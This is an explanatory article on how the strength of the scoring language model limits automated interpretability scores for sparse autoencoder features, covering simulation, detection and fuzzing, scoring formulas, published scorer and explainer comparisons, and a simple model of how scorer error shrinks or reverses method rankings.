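# How the strength of the scoring model limits automated interpretability results

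## What is an automated interpretability score, and where does the scoring model enter it?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the internal units of another neural network respond to, and to grade those descriptions. One language model, the explainer, is given text on which a unit is active and writes a short explanation. Another, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict where in other text the unit will be active. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the unit's real activity. Researchers use the score to find units worth studying further, to compare ways of writing explanations, and to compare ways of dividing a network into units.

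The network under study is the subject model. Its neurons are the obvious units to explain, but most of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that reproduces the subject model's activations $x$ at some layer:

$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping almost every entry of $f$ at zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and researchers hope that a feature, unlike a neuron, responds to one describable thing. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs in which a few dozen features are non-zero at a time. The largest has 262,000 features, too many for people to label by hand.

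### One feature through the pipeline

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline first runs the subject model and the SAE over ten million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and records where each feature is non-zero. For each feature, it then picks 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, puts delimiters around the activating tokens, lists their activation strengths, and gives all of this to the explainer. One example in their scoring prompts is a feature that responds to positions in American football. Its explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position."

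The scorer then gets this sentence and a shuffled handful of passages, some activating and some not, and answers 1 or 0 for each. The passages should be new. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, insist on separate data for explaining and testing, since an explanation can otherwise do well by fitting the quirks of the examples used to produce it.

Their paper also makes it easy to see where the scoring model enters. They rewrite 19 existing evaluation methods in one form,

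$$\text{score} = M(a, c)$$

where $a$ lists the unit's true activations on the test data, $c$ lists how far the explanation applies to each test item, and $M$ is some measure of agreement. An evaluator has to choose $M$, the source of $c$, the granularity (whole passages or single tokens) and the test data. The text of the explanation appears nowhere in the formula. It affects the score only through $c$, and in automated interpretability $c$ is whatever the scorer wrote down. The score therefore grades the explanation as one particular model understood it.

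### Simulation

The loop comes from OpenAI, in May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to explain the neurons of GPT-2 and to test the explanations. According to class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran the subject model on 50,000 texts and showed the explainer the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 then predicted from the explanation how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a test text. In this role the scorer is called a simulator. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between true activations $a_i$ and predicted ones $\hat{a}_i$, with all tokens of all test texts pooled, as Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out:

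$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Suppose a feature is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". On the words "we just won't stop", its true activations are 0, 0, 0, 8 (treating each word as one token), and a simulator predicts 0, 0, 4, 8. The correlation between them is 0.87. Multiplying every prediction by ten wouldn't change the correlation, so the simulator has to match the pattern of activations but not their scale. Predictions unrelated to the true activations have an average correlation of 0, which is the chance level. If the simulator predicts the same value everywhere, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

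Bills and colleagues used correlation as a proxy for the test they regarded as the gold standard, which was to replace a neuron's activations with the simulated ones inside GPT-2 and measure how much the model's output changed. That test took too much compute to run widely, and they found correlation a reasonable substitute. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority scored poorly. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which the company took to mean that "according to GPT-4" they covered most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Every score of this kind needs such a qualifier because it depends on the scoring model.

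Because neurons are rarely active, a random sample of text may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of the most activating texts and random ones. On such a mix, an explanation that is far too broad can often score as well as a correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues took correct labels for what a unit responds to, added an equal number of random false ones, and checked whether the score dropped, as it should. The correlation dropped for 99.9% of units with uniform sampling, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling.

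### Detection and fuzzing

The research group EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing a year later, in a July 2024 post. Paulo and colleagues developed them in a paper that first circulated in 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer labels the passage 1 if those tokens fit the explanation and 0 if they don't. For the football feature, a passage with "tight end" marked should get a 1. A sentence about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked should get a 0, even though the sentence is about football.

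Cost was one reason for the change. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer can return predictions for all tokens at once, and $18,700 if it must produce them one at a time. The $3,600 version needs the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which the providers of the best closed models do not give out.

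Paulo and colleagues also conclude that an explanation should work as a classifier, separating activating passages from the rest. An SAE feature is zero nearly everywhere, so a predictor that knows only whether it is on or off captures most of its variation. People usually ran simulation mainly on activating text. EleutherAI again uses the "stop" feature as an example: a simulator that marks "stop" in every context can still reach a high correlation, although the explanation misses the condition that matters. EleutherAI also claimed in the post that detection and fuzzing are easier tasks, so smaller, faster models can give reliable scores.

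Fuzzing and detection can give the same explanation very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information, which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The explanation identifies the right words but hardly narrows down the contexts, because such verbs are so common. Across 81 explanations, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three scores therefore track human judgment to some degree, but they leave plenty of room for error on any one feature.

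### From answers to a number

The usual summary of yes/no answers is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on non-activating ones:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages answered 1}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{non-activating passages answered 0}}{\text{all non-activating passages}}\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt includes a demonstration batch of five passages for the football feature. The passages mention the tight end Rob Gronkowski, the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end from Louisiana State, videos that are not eligible for ads, and a tackle and a guard on an offensive line. The correct answer is [1,0,0,0,1], which marks the first and last passages as activating. Suppose a scorer returns [1,0,1,0,0]. It has found one of the two activating passages and rejected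 two of the three others, so its balanced accuracy is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58.

The chance level is 0.5. A scorer that always answers 1 gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong, and a coin flip gets half of each right on average. Single batches are very noisy. A coin-flipping scorer would reach 0.58 or better on this one 47% of the time. Real pipelines pool many batches. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, and when they gave the scorer random explanations, the median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing and about 0 for simulation.

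Some scorers return a degree of confidence instead of a bare 1 or 0. The usual measure is then AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher confidence $s$ than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

Chance is again 0.5. When the scorer gives only 1s and 0s, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. When it gives confidences, AUROC can be much higher. If the scorer above had given confidences of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, a cut-off at 0.5 would produce the same answers and the same balanced accuracy of 0.58. But AUROC would be 0.83, because five of the six possible pairs are in the right order.

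Papers do not agree on which formula to use, even under similar names. Detection is scored by AUROC in the work of van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, and by balanced accuracy in EleutherAI's post. The benchmark suite SAEBench uses plain accuracy over 14 short windows, four of them drawn from activating text and ten at random, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out. An "InterpScore" in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, over four active and four inactive passages. Applied to the football batch, the formulas give:

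| Formula | Answer [1,0,1,0,0] | Always 1 | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, or AUROC on bare answers | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean of the two accuracies | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

Under plain accuracy, a scorer that rejects everything does as well on this batch as one that found Gronkowski. On SAEBench's mix, the scorer that rejects everything would get 10/14, or 0.71, provided none of the random windows activates the feature. The harmonic mean gives that scorer zero, and it gives a scorer that flips a coin about 0.43 on average with four passages of each kind. Readers therefore need to know which formula produced a reported 0.7 before they can judge whether it is a good score.

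Balanced accuracy can overrate explanations of rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and the explanation fits that passage and one other. Half of the passages the explanation picks out are wrong, yet its balanced accuracy over the 1,000 passages is 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues found that both balanced accuracy and AUROC favour overly generic explanations for this reason, and they advise against relying on either alone.

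### Five places for a low score to come from

The explanation and the scorer both contributed to the 0.58 on the football batch. Someone who read the explanation broadly, as covering any football position, would answer [1,0,1,0,1] and get 0.83. Someone who read it strictly, as tight ends only, would answer [1,0,0,0,0] and get 0.75. Neither reading gives the correct answer, so part of the loss comes from the explanation. The rest comes from the scorer, which accepted the defensive end but rejected the tackle and the guard, a pattern that fits neither reading. The two causes are easy to separate when all five passages are visible, but results across thousands of features are usually reported only as an average, which doesn't separate them.

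A low score may be due to the feature itself. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, and a better scorer might not have raised it much.

In other cases the feature is fine but the explanation is poor. When the explainer was given a random sample of one feature's activating passages, it produced a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which got a detection score of 0.54, close to chance. When it was given only the passages with the strongest activations, it produced an explanation about food and leftovers, and the same feature scored 0.89.

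The scorer can fail at the task even when the explanation is good. EleutherAI reported that its fuzzing scorer did very badly at spotting wrongly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model. Different scoring models also give different scores to the same explanation.

The score also depends on the test items. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and varied other parts of the pipeline. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Items can also raise a score if the way a pipeline cuts or marks its passages reveals the answer.

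The last step is the code that reads the scorer's reply. Under the detection prompt, the scorer must return only a Python list. If it adds a sentence of commentary or returns four answers for five passages, the code has to drop the batch, guess, or count it as wrong, and each choice gives a different average.

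## How much do scores rise when the explaining or scoring model gets stronger?

A team can upgrade the explainer, the scorer, or both. If the explanations stay the same and only the scorer changes, any change in the score comes from the scorer. If only the explainer gets stronger, a rise in the score means that the new explanations are better, at least for a reader like that scorer. If the team upgrades both at once, it can't tell how much of the rise came from better explanations and how much from better scoring.

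In 2023, Bills and colleagues tested stronger explainers and stronger simulators on neurons. The average score rose with the explainer's capabilities, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Larger simulators also did better, but human evaluation showed that they still performed worse than people. GPT-4 was also worse than people at explaining.

In a third experiment, Bills and colleagues varied the size of the subject model and found that scores fell sharply as it grew. They suggested that the later layers of larger models may be harder to explain. Researchers have since moved to both larger subject models and stronger scorers, so a trend in published scores is hard to attribute to either change.

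### Two experiments in one grid

The clearest figures for SAE features come from Paulo and colleagues. Their default pipeline uses Llama 3.1 70B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, as both explainer and scorer. From there, they replaced one model at a time. Each cell below gives the median fuzzing, detection and simulation scores, in that order. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

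| Who explains | Llama 8B scores | Llama 70B scores | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | – | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.26 | – |
| Llama 70B | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.26 | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.30 | – |
| Humans | – | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.36 | – |

The Llama 70B row shows the scorer experiment, and the Llama 70B column shows the explainer experiment. The cell where they meet is the default pipeline. The yes/no tests use more than 500 features, while simulation and the human explanations cover only 100.

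### A stronger scorer with the same explanations

Replacing the 8B scorer with the 70B one raises the median score by 0.06 for fuzzing, 0.04 for detection and 0.03 for simulation. Replacing the 70B scorer with Claude leaves fuzzing unchanged and lowers detection by 0.02, but raises simulation by another 0.04. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to simulation being the more complex task. Predicting a value for every token gives a more capable model more room to improve than answering yes or no once per passage does.

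A difference of 0.06 is large compared with the differences researchers use these scores to detect. In the same paper, with Llama 70B as the scorer, an SAE with 16,000 features has a median fuzzing score of 0.73 and one with 131,000 features has 0.76. Making the SAE eight times wider thus raises the median half as much as replacing the 8B scorer. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 also adds 0.03. If one group scored the wide SAE with Llama 8B and another scored the narrow one with Llama 70B, their published medians would be 0.70 and 0.73, and the narrow SAE would look better. A scorer mismatch of this size would not reverse larger differences. When Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 most active neurons on each token, those neurons had a median of 0.62, well below the SAE features under either scorer.

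EleutherAI claims that small models can reliably score the yes/no tests, fuzzing and detection. In these results, the 8B scorer's median, measured from the chance level, is 77% of the 70B scorer's on fuzzing (0.20 versus 0.26), 83% on detection and 90% on simulation. The comparison is rough because accuracies and correlations are different scales, but it doesn't suggest that using an 8B scorer lowers scores less on fuzzing and detection than on simulation. EleutherAI's claim could still be true, because a scorer that gave every explanation a slightly lower score could still compare them reliably, as long as it scored all of them.

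The levelling-off above 70B is less certain than the rise below it. With about 500 features and the spread that Paulo and colleagues report, each median has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the fall in the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.72 could easily be noise. They also developed their prompts and setup on Llama 3.1 70B, which they mention as a possible reason why Claude did no better as an explainer. The same choice could have limited Claude's performance as a scorer.

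Scores are also more spread out with Claude as the scorer, which the median doesn't show. The middle half of the detection scores runs from 0.63 to 0.85 with the 70B scorer and from 0.58 to 0.87 with Claude. On fuzzing the range widens slightly, from 0.67–0.86 to 0.66–0.88. A better scorer could well produce this pattern. If an explanation is wrong, a scorer that follows it will give wrong answers, and the score should fall. A weaker scorer might do better on the same explanation by ignoring part of it and guessing from the passages. But Claude may instead be more erratic on this prompt, and the published quartiles fit both accounts. Either way, a flat median is weak evidence that scorers have stopped improving.

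Some of the continued 0.04 rise in simulation scores may come from a change of procedure. The efficient way of running a simulator doesn't work with closed models like Claude, so the procedures would differ if Paulo and colleagues used it for Llama and had Claude write out its predictions. The published quartiles for simulation may also describe something other than the variation between features. For the 70B simulator they are 0.28 and 0.32, which would put half of the features within 0.04 of each other, although fuzzing scores for the same pipeline spread over nearly five times that range.

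### The matching 8B rows

In the grid, Llama 8B has the same three medians as explainer and as scorer. Its quartiles also match on fuzzing (0.60 and 0.81) and detection (0.59 and 0.81). The two Llama 70B results should be identical because they describe the same pipeline. But the two 8B results come from different experiments, with different explanations and different scorers, so there is no reason for these medians and quartiles to agree to two decimal places.

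An earlier version of the paper also reports a run in which Llama 70B explained and Llama 8B scored, but with a median of 0.69 on both fuzzing and detection, and fuzzing quartiles of 0.61 and 0.77. So the figures for the 8B scorer changed between versions, and the new ones match those for the 8B explainer. Somebody may have copied the explainer's results into the scorer's table by mistake, or the team may have rerun the scoring and happened to get matching numbers. The simulation results seem to come from separate runs, since their quartiles differ (0.23 and 0.30 for the explainer, 0.25 and 0.31 for the scorer). The earlier version already called the small scorer "as bad as" the small explainer, so their medians were similar before the figures changed.

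The two versions report similar drops in score when the 8B scorer replaces the 70B one, 0.06 or 0.07 on fuzzing and 0.04 or 0.05 on detection. The middle half of the fuzzing scores spans 0.19 with the 70B scorer. With the 8B scorer, it spans 0.16 in the earlier version and 0.21 in the later one. The versions therefore give opposite answers on whether a small scorer narrows the spread of scores, and only the per-feature scores could show which is correct.

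### A stronger explainer with the same scorer

Explanations by Llama 70B score higher than those by Llama 8B on every test, by margins that happen to match those in the scorer experiment. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the explainer changes no median score by more than 0.01. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off, and note that human explanations do no better than the models' on fuzzing or detection.

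But human explanations are clearly better on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude's. They also do slightly better on embedding scoring, in which a small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the passages are ranked by their similarity to the explanation. The AUROC of this ranking is 0.71 for human explanations, 0.70 for Claude's and 0.67 for Llama 70B's.

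The simulation result makes the saturation harder to interpret. If the models' explanations were already as good as explanations of these features can be, human explanations should not have scored 20% higher with the same simulator. It seems more likely that fuzzing and detection miss some real differences in quality. In fuzzing, the wrong items are passages with randomly chosen tokens marked. A rough idea of the feature is often enough to reject those, so a more exact explanation gains little. Exactness should matter more in simulation, where the scorer must predict a value for every token. The human advantage also fits the 2023 finding that people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did. But it was measured on 100 features with one simulator, and nobody has shown that it would hold with Claude as the scorer.

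The fixed scorer could also hide improvements in the explanations. Suppose Claude correctly explains that a feature responds to a word only in a certain grammatical position. If Llama 70B can't apply that condition reliably, the explanation may score no higher than a vaguer one. A difference might appear if Claude scored both sets of explanations, but that comparison needs a result from one of the empty cells in the grid.

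Another empty cell is the one for an 8B model in both roles, which someone with a small budget might use. If the two losses added up, the median score would be about 0.64 on fuzzing and 0.66 on detection. The combined loss could be larger if a weak scorer does especially badly with vague explanations, or smaller if a model scores more accurately from explanations in its own wording.

Van der Ben and colleagues ran a newer version of the explainer experiment in 2026. They kept Gemini Flash as the scorer and compared explanations by Gemini Flash with explanations by GPT-4o-mini. Mean detection scores were similar, but the two explainers led to substantially different lists of the most interpretable features. To measure the stability of individual scores, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

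$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across the explainers. A value of 1 would mean that changing the explainer did not change any feature's score.

| Test | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
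| Detection | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Simulation | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Fuzzing | 0.30 | 0.13 |

For fuzzing, the confidence intervals include zero on both subject models. Two explainers with nearly the same average score can therefore score very differently on a given feature. This is also a reason for caution about the comparison between Claude and Llama 70B, which Paulo and colleagues report only as medians and quartiles.

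General capability may also be the wrong measure of an explainer's strength. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe features and other internal computations, using results from existing interpretability techniques as the ground truth. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was significantly more capable. The proposed reason is that a model has privileged access to its own internals. An outside explainer like Claude sees only the example passages, and extra capability can't supply information that those passages lack.

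### What newer work adds about scorers

Most later work uses only one scorer. *SAEBench* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge for its detection-style score. Van der Ben and colleagues deliberately kept Gemini Flash fixed and left the scorer's effect to earlier studies. Using one scorer makes comparisons within each project cleaner, but readers can't tell how much the results depend on that scorer.

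In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each write descriptions of features and test the other's descriptions on up to 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature. This is a sensible check that a result doesn't depend on one model's habits, but it can't isolate the scorer's effect because the explainer changes whenever the scorer does. If scores were higher with Mistral testing, Mistral could be the better scorer or Qwen could be the better explainer. If each model also tested its own descriptions, the researchers could compare the two scorers on the same descriptions.

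Chen tested two scorers on windows of natural text cut at random positions. The first, Jev, reached a correlation of 0.331 over 49 features, compared with 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. The second, an open 8B simulator, also used the explanations, so an 8B model can do more than guess on such text. But the two scorers produce their predictions in different ways, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of scorer strength.

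There is little evidence on scoring models smaller than 8B. A limited search of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no measurement of a smaller language model scoring explanations of SAE features by detection, fuzzing or simulation. It also found no version of the grid with 2026's frontier models. The closest evidence is from embedding scoring. Paulo and colleagues compared a model of 400 million parameters with one of 7 billion and found similar scores, though they thought they hadn't investigated the method enough. The similarity may also be specific to embedding scoring, which only measures how similar two pieces of text are. Embedding scores have a rank correlation of only 0.41 with fuzzing scores and 0.33 with simulation scores, so they can't substitute for either.

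The fuzzing score falls by 0.06 from the larger Llama scorer to the one about a ninth its size. Extending that line puts a 1B scorer near 0.64, but for an untrained 1B or 3B scorer this is a guess, because two points can't show whether the decline is steady. Scores may drop abruptly if a small model can't follow the prompt or return a list of the right length, while training a small model specifically for scoring could raise them. Measuring the difference would require scoring the same explanations with the small model and a stronger one.

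## Why does a weak scorer shrink the differences between methods, and can it reverse them?

A weak scorer pulls scores towards chance, and therefore towards each other. A useless explanation scores about 0.5 with any scorer, so scoring errors don't lower its score, while a good explanation loses some of its advantage with every answer the scorer gets wrong. If a weak scorer instead took 0.06 off every score, the gaps between methods would stay the same size, which would do little harm to a comparison.

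### A simple model of scorer error

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. The model behind it is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published paper.

Imagine a perfect reader who applies an explanation exactly as written. The reader says "yes" to a share $t$ of the activating passages and a share $f$ of the non-activating ones. The reader's balanced accuracy $B$ is then

$$B = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{t - f}{2}$$

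$B$ depends on the explanation and the test passages, but not on the scorer. Now suppose that the real scorer misses a fraction $a$ of the reader's "yes" answers and wrongly says "yes" to a fraction $b$ of the reader's "no" answers. Suppose also that these mistakes have nothing to do with whether the feature is really active. The scorer then says "yes" to this share of the activating passages:

$$t(1 - a) + (1 - t)b = b + t(1 - a - b)$$

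For non-activating passages, the share is $b + f(1 - a - b)$. Balanced accuracy depends only on the difference between the two shares, so the lone $b$ cancels, and the measured score $S$ is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(B - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - a - b)$$

The last bracket is the scorer's factor, $k = 1 - a - b$. It is 1 for a scorer that makes no errors and 0 for one that outputs "yes" equally often regardless of what the explanation implies.

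For example, an explanation might lead the perfect reader to answer "yes" to 90 of 100 activating passages and 10 of 100 non-activating ones, so $B$ is 0.90. A scorer that changes 30% of the reader's "yes" answers to "no" and half of the "no" answers to "yes" has a factor of 0.2. It answers "yes" to 68 activating passages (63 of the reader's 90, plus 5 of the other 10) and 52 non-activating ones (7 of the reader's 10, plus 45 of the other 90). Its balanced accuracy is (0.68 + 0.48)/2, or 0.58.

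| | Perfect reader | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better explanation | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Worse explanation | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The factor can't exceed 1, so the measured gap can't be larger than the perfect reader's gap. A scorer that agrees with the perfect reader on 60% of answers, averaged over the reader's "yes" and "no" answers, has a factor of only 0.2. At 95% agreement, the factor is 0.9.

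### How many more features a weak scorer needs

The number of features needed to detect a gap between methods grows with the inverse square of the gap's size. At equal noise, detecting a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.09 therefore takes about 20 times as many features. The fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues got from Llama 70B had a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 across features. If both scorers' scores have that spread, a team needs about 38 features per method with the strong scorer and about 770 with the weak one for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

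Equal noise is a pessimistic assumption. In the model, the real differences between features shrink along with the gap between methods. The noise from the choice of test passages does not shrink, but testing more passages per feature reduces its effect. With 10 passages of each kind per feature, the team with the weak scorer would need about 520 features per method, compared with about 50 for the strong scorer. With 100 of each kind, the team with the weak scorer would need only about 85. So a team that can't afford a better scorer can recover much of the lost precision by testing more passages, but only if the scorer's mistakes are independent from one passage to the next. If the scorer misinterprets the explanation, it will make the same mistake on every passage.

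The shrinkage is harder to notice with plain accuracy than with balanced accuracy. A scorer that misses 80% of the reader's "yes" answers and never adds any also has a factor of 0.2. On SAEBench's mix of four activating and ten random windows, this scorer would give the two explanations in the table plain accuracies of 0.75 and 0.73. The gap is again 0.02, but the scores look fairly good because answering "no" every time already gives 0.71.

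Simulation scores shrink in a similar way. The classical attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, describes how random measurement error weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, the share of each one's variance that isn't error. The pipeline records the feature's activations exactly, so their reliability is 1 and only the simulator's matters. If the simulator's reliability is 0.25, two explanations that would get correlations of 0.60 and 0.40 with a perfectly reliable simulator get 0.30 and 0.20. In both formulas, the scorer multiplies an explanation's distance from chance by a number below 1.

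### Correcting for a known factor

Solving the first formula for $B$ gives a correction:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{S - \tfrac{1}{2}}{k}$$

A team could estimate $k$ by giving a sample of the same explanations and passages to a much better reader, such as a careful person or a frontier model, and counting how often the weak scorer disagrees with it. EleutherAI suggested something similar in 2024, which was to estimate a calibration curve between scorers of different sizes. If the simple model holds, that curve is a straight line through the point (0.5, 0.5).

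The correction is of little use for single features. Near chance, a balanced accuracy from 100 passages of each kind has a standard error of about 0.035. Dividing by $k = 0.20$ raises that to about 0.17, so a mediocre explanation could easily get a corrected score of 0.90. Averages over many features are much less noisy, but they are still sensitive to errors in $k$. If the true $k$ is 0.17 or 0.23 instead of 0.20, a measured 0.58 corresponds to 0.97 or 0.85.

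The correction also doesn't make a comparison more sensitive, because it enlarges the noise as much as the gap. Its main use is to put scores from different scorers on one scale. Based on the median fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues report, Llama 8B's factor is about 77% of Llama 70B's, so a median of 0.70 from the smaller scorer would mean the same as 0.76 from the larger one. This conversion assumes that each scorer's factor is the same for all explanations. If so, the spread of scores across features should also be narrower with the smaller scorer, but the two versions of their paper give conflicting accounts of whether it was.

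### How the order can reverse

If the factor is positive and the same for every explanation, shrinkage cannot change which method scores higher on average, although noise still can in a small sample. If $a + b$ is more than 1, the factor is negative and every comparison is reversed. This can happen when the scorer swaps the meanings of 1 and 0, and it is easy to notice because good explanations then score below 0.5.

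It is harder to notice a reversal when the factor depends on the style of the explanation. Suppose one method writes long explanations with several conditions, and a perfect reader would score 0.90 with them. Another method lists keywords, and the perfect reader would score 0.80. A weak scorer can match keywords fairly well but often loses track of the conditions, so its factor is 0.6 for the keyword lists and 0.3 for the longer explanations:

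$$0.5 + 0.40 \times 0.3 = 0.62, \qquad 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.6 = 0.68$$

The worse method now wins by 0.06. More features would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer, because the error is systematic. The order reverses whenever

$$\frac{k_1}{k_2} < \frac{B_2 - \frac{1}{2}}{B_1 - \frac{1}{2}}$$

where method 1 is the better one. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.75, so the scorer has to be at least a quarter less effective on the better explanations. For methods with true scores of 0.82 and 0.80, a difference of a little over 6% is enough. Reversals are therefore most likely between methods that are already close, and many published comparisons are of that kind.

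A scorer's sensitivity to style is hard to measure because changing the style usually changes the content too. When van der Ben and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, simulation scores on the subject model Apertus-8B fell for both of their explainers. The short explanations may have been easier to apply but less complete, or they may have been harder to apply, and we can't tell which from the scores. Simple rewording had little effect on the averages. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.660 and 0.671 across an original explanation and three paraphrases. But the paraphrases kept the same meaning and were not prompted to be longer, shorter or more conditional.

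Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to notice whether the marked text was part of a link, while in simulation it had to decide which parts of the link activated the feature. The explanation doesn't specify those parts, so even a perfect reader would have lost marks on simulation. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the scorer has a lower factor on the harder task.

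To show that the scorer can reverse the ranking of two methods, an experiment would need to have two scorers grade the same explanations from both methods. The scorer experiment by Paulo and colleagues used only one set of explanations, so it can show shrinkage but not a reversal.

### Do rankings survive a change of scorer?

EleutherAI reported in 2024 that the same explanation gets different detection and fuzzing scores from scorers of different sizes, but that the scores correlate across sizes. The post shows this in plots, without giving a correlation coefficient. It also describes Llama and Claude as similar evaluators on detection.

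A high correlation between two scorers' results on individual features is encouraging for picking out the best-explained features, but it is weaker support for comparing methods. Feature scores range from about chance to nearly 1, so two scorers can agree well overall and still disagree about a difference of 0.03 between two methods. A high correlation also doesn't rule out shrinkage, since multiplying every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor produces scores that still have a correlation of 1 with the originals.

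Paulo and colleagues provide a less direct test. They correlated simulation scores with four other scores, first with Llama 70B as the simulator and then with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the four, surprisal, measures how much better a language model predicts activating text when it has the explanation. They used Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings.

| Simulation compared with | Llama, 800 features | Llama, 100 features | Claude, same 100 features |
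|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All four correlations are higher with Claude, as expected if Claude adds less noise to the ranking. But the increases are small, and the four results are not independent because they all use the same simulation scores from Claude. Moving from 800 features to 100 changed the correlations by 0.06 to 0.14, at least as much as changing the simulator did.

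The pattern also doesn't fit the attenuation formula very well. If Claude were only a more reliable simulator, all four correlations should rise by the same proportion, but they rise by similar amounts, 0.06 to 0.08, which is 9% for fuzzing and 50% for embedding. With 100 features, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1, so the mismatch could be chance. It could also mean that Claude simulates differently, for example by relying more on context. The rank correlation between Llama's and Claude's simulation scores on these 100 features would show more directly whether the ranking of features stays the same when the simulator changes.

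### Rankings under a fixed scorer

Scorer strength is only one of the things that can reorder features. Van der Ben and colleagues measured several others in 2026. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 active features per experiment, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the text corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub)
- the draw of examples, with five random sets of ten from each feature's 100 most activating passages
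- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

They also compared three SAE designs. Besides the three familiar tests, they used purity, for which the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept. Purity is high if the passages that express the concept are also those that activate the feature most.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout, so the results show how far a comparison can be trusted when other parts of the pipeline change, but not how much changing the scorer would affect it.

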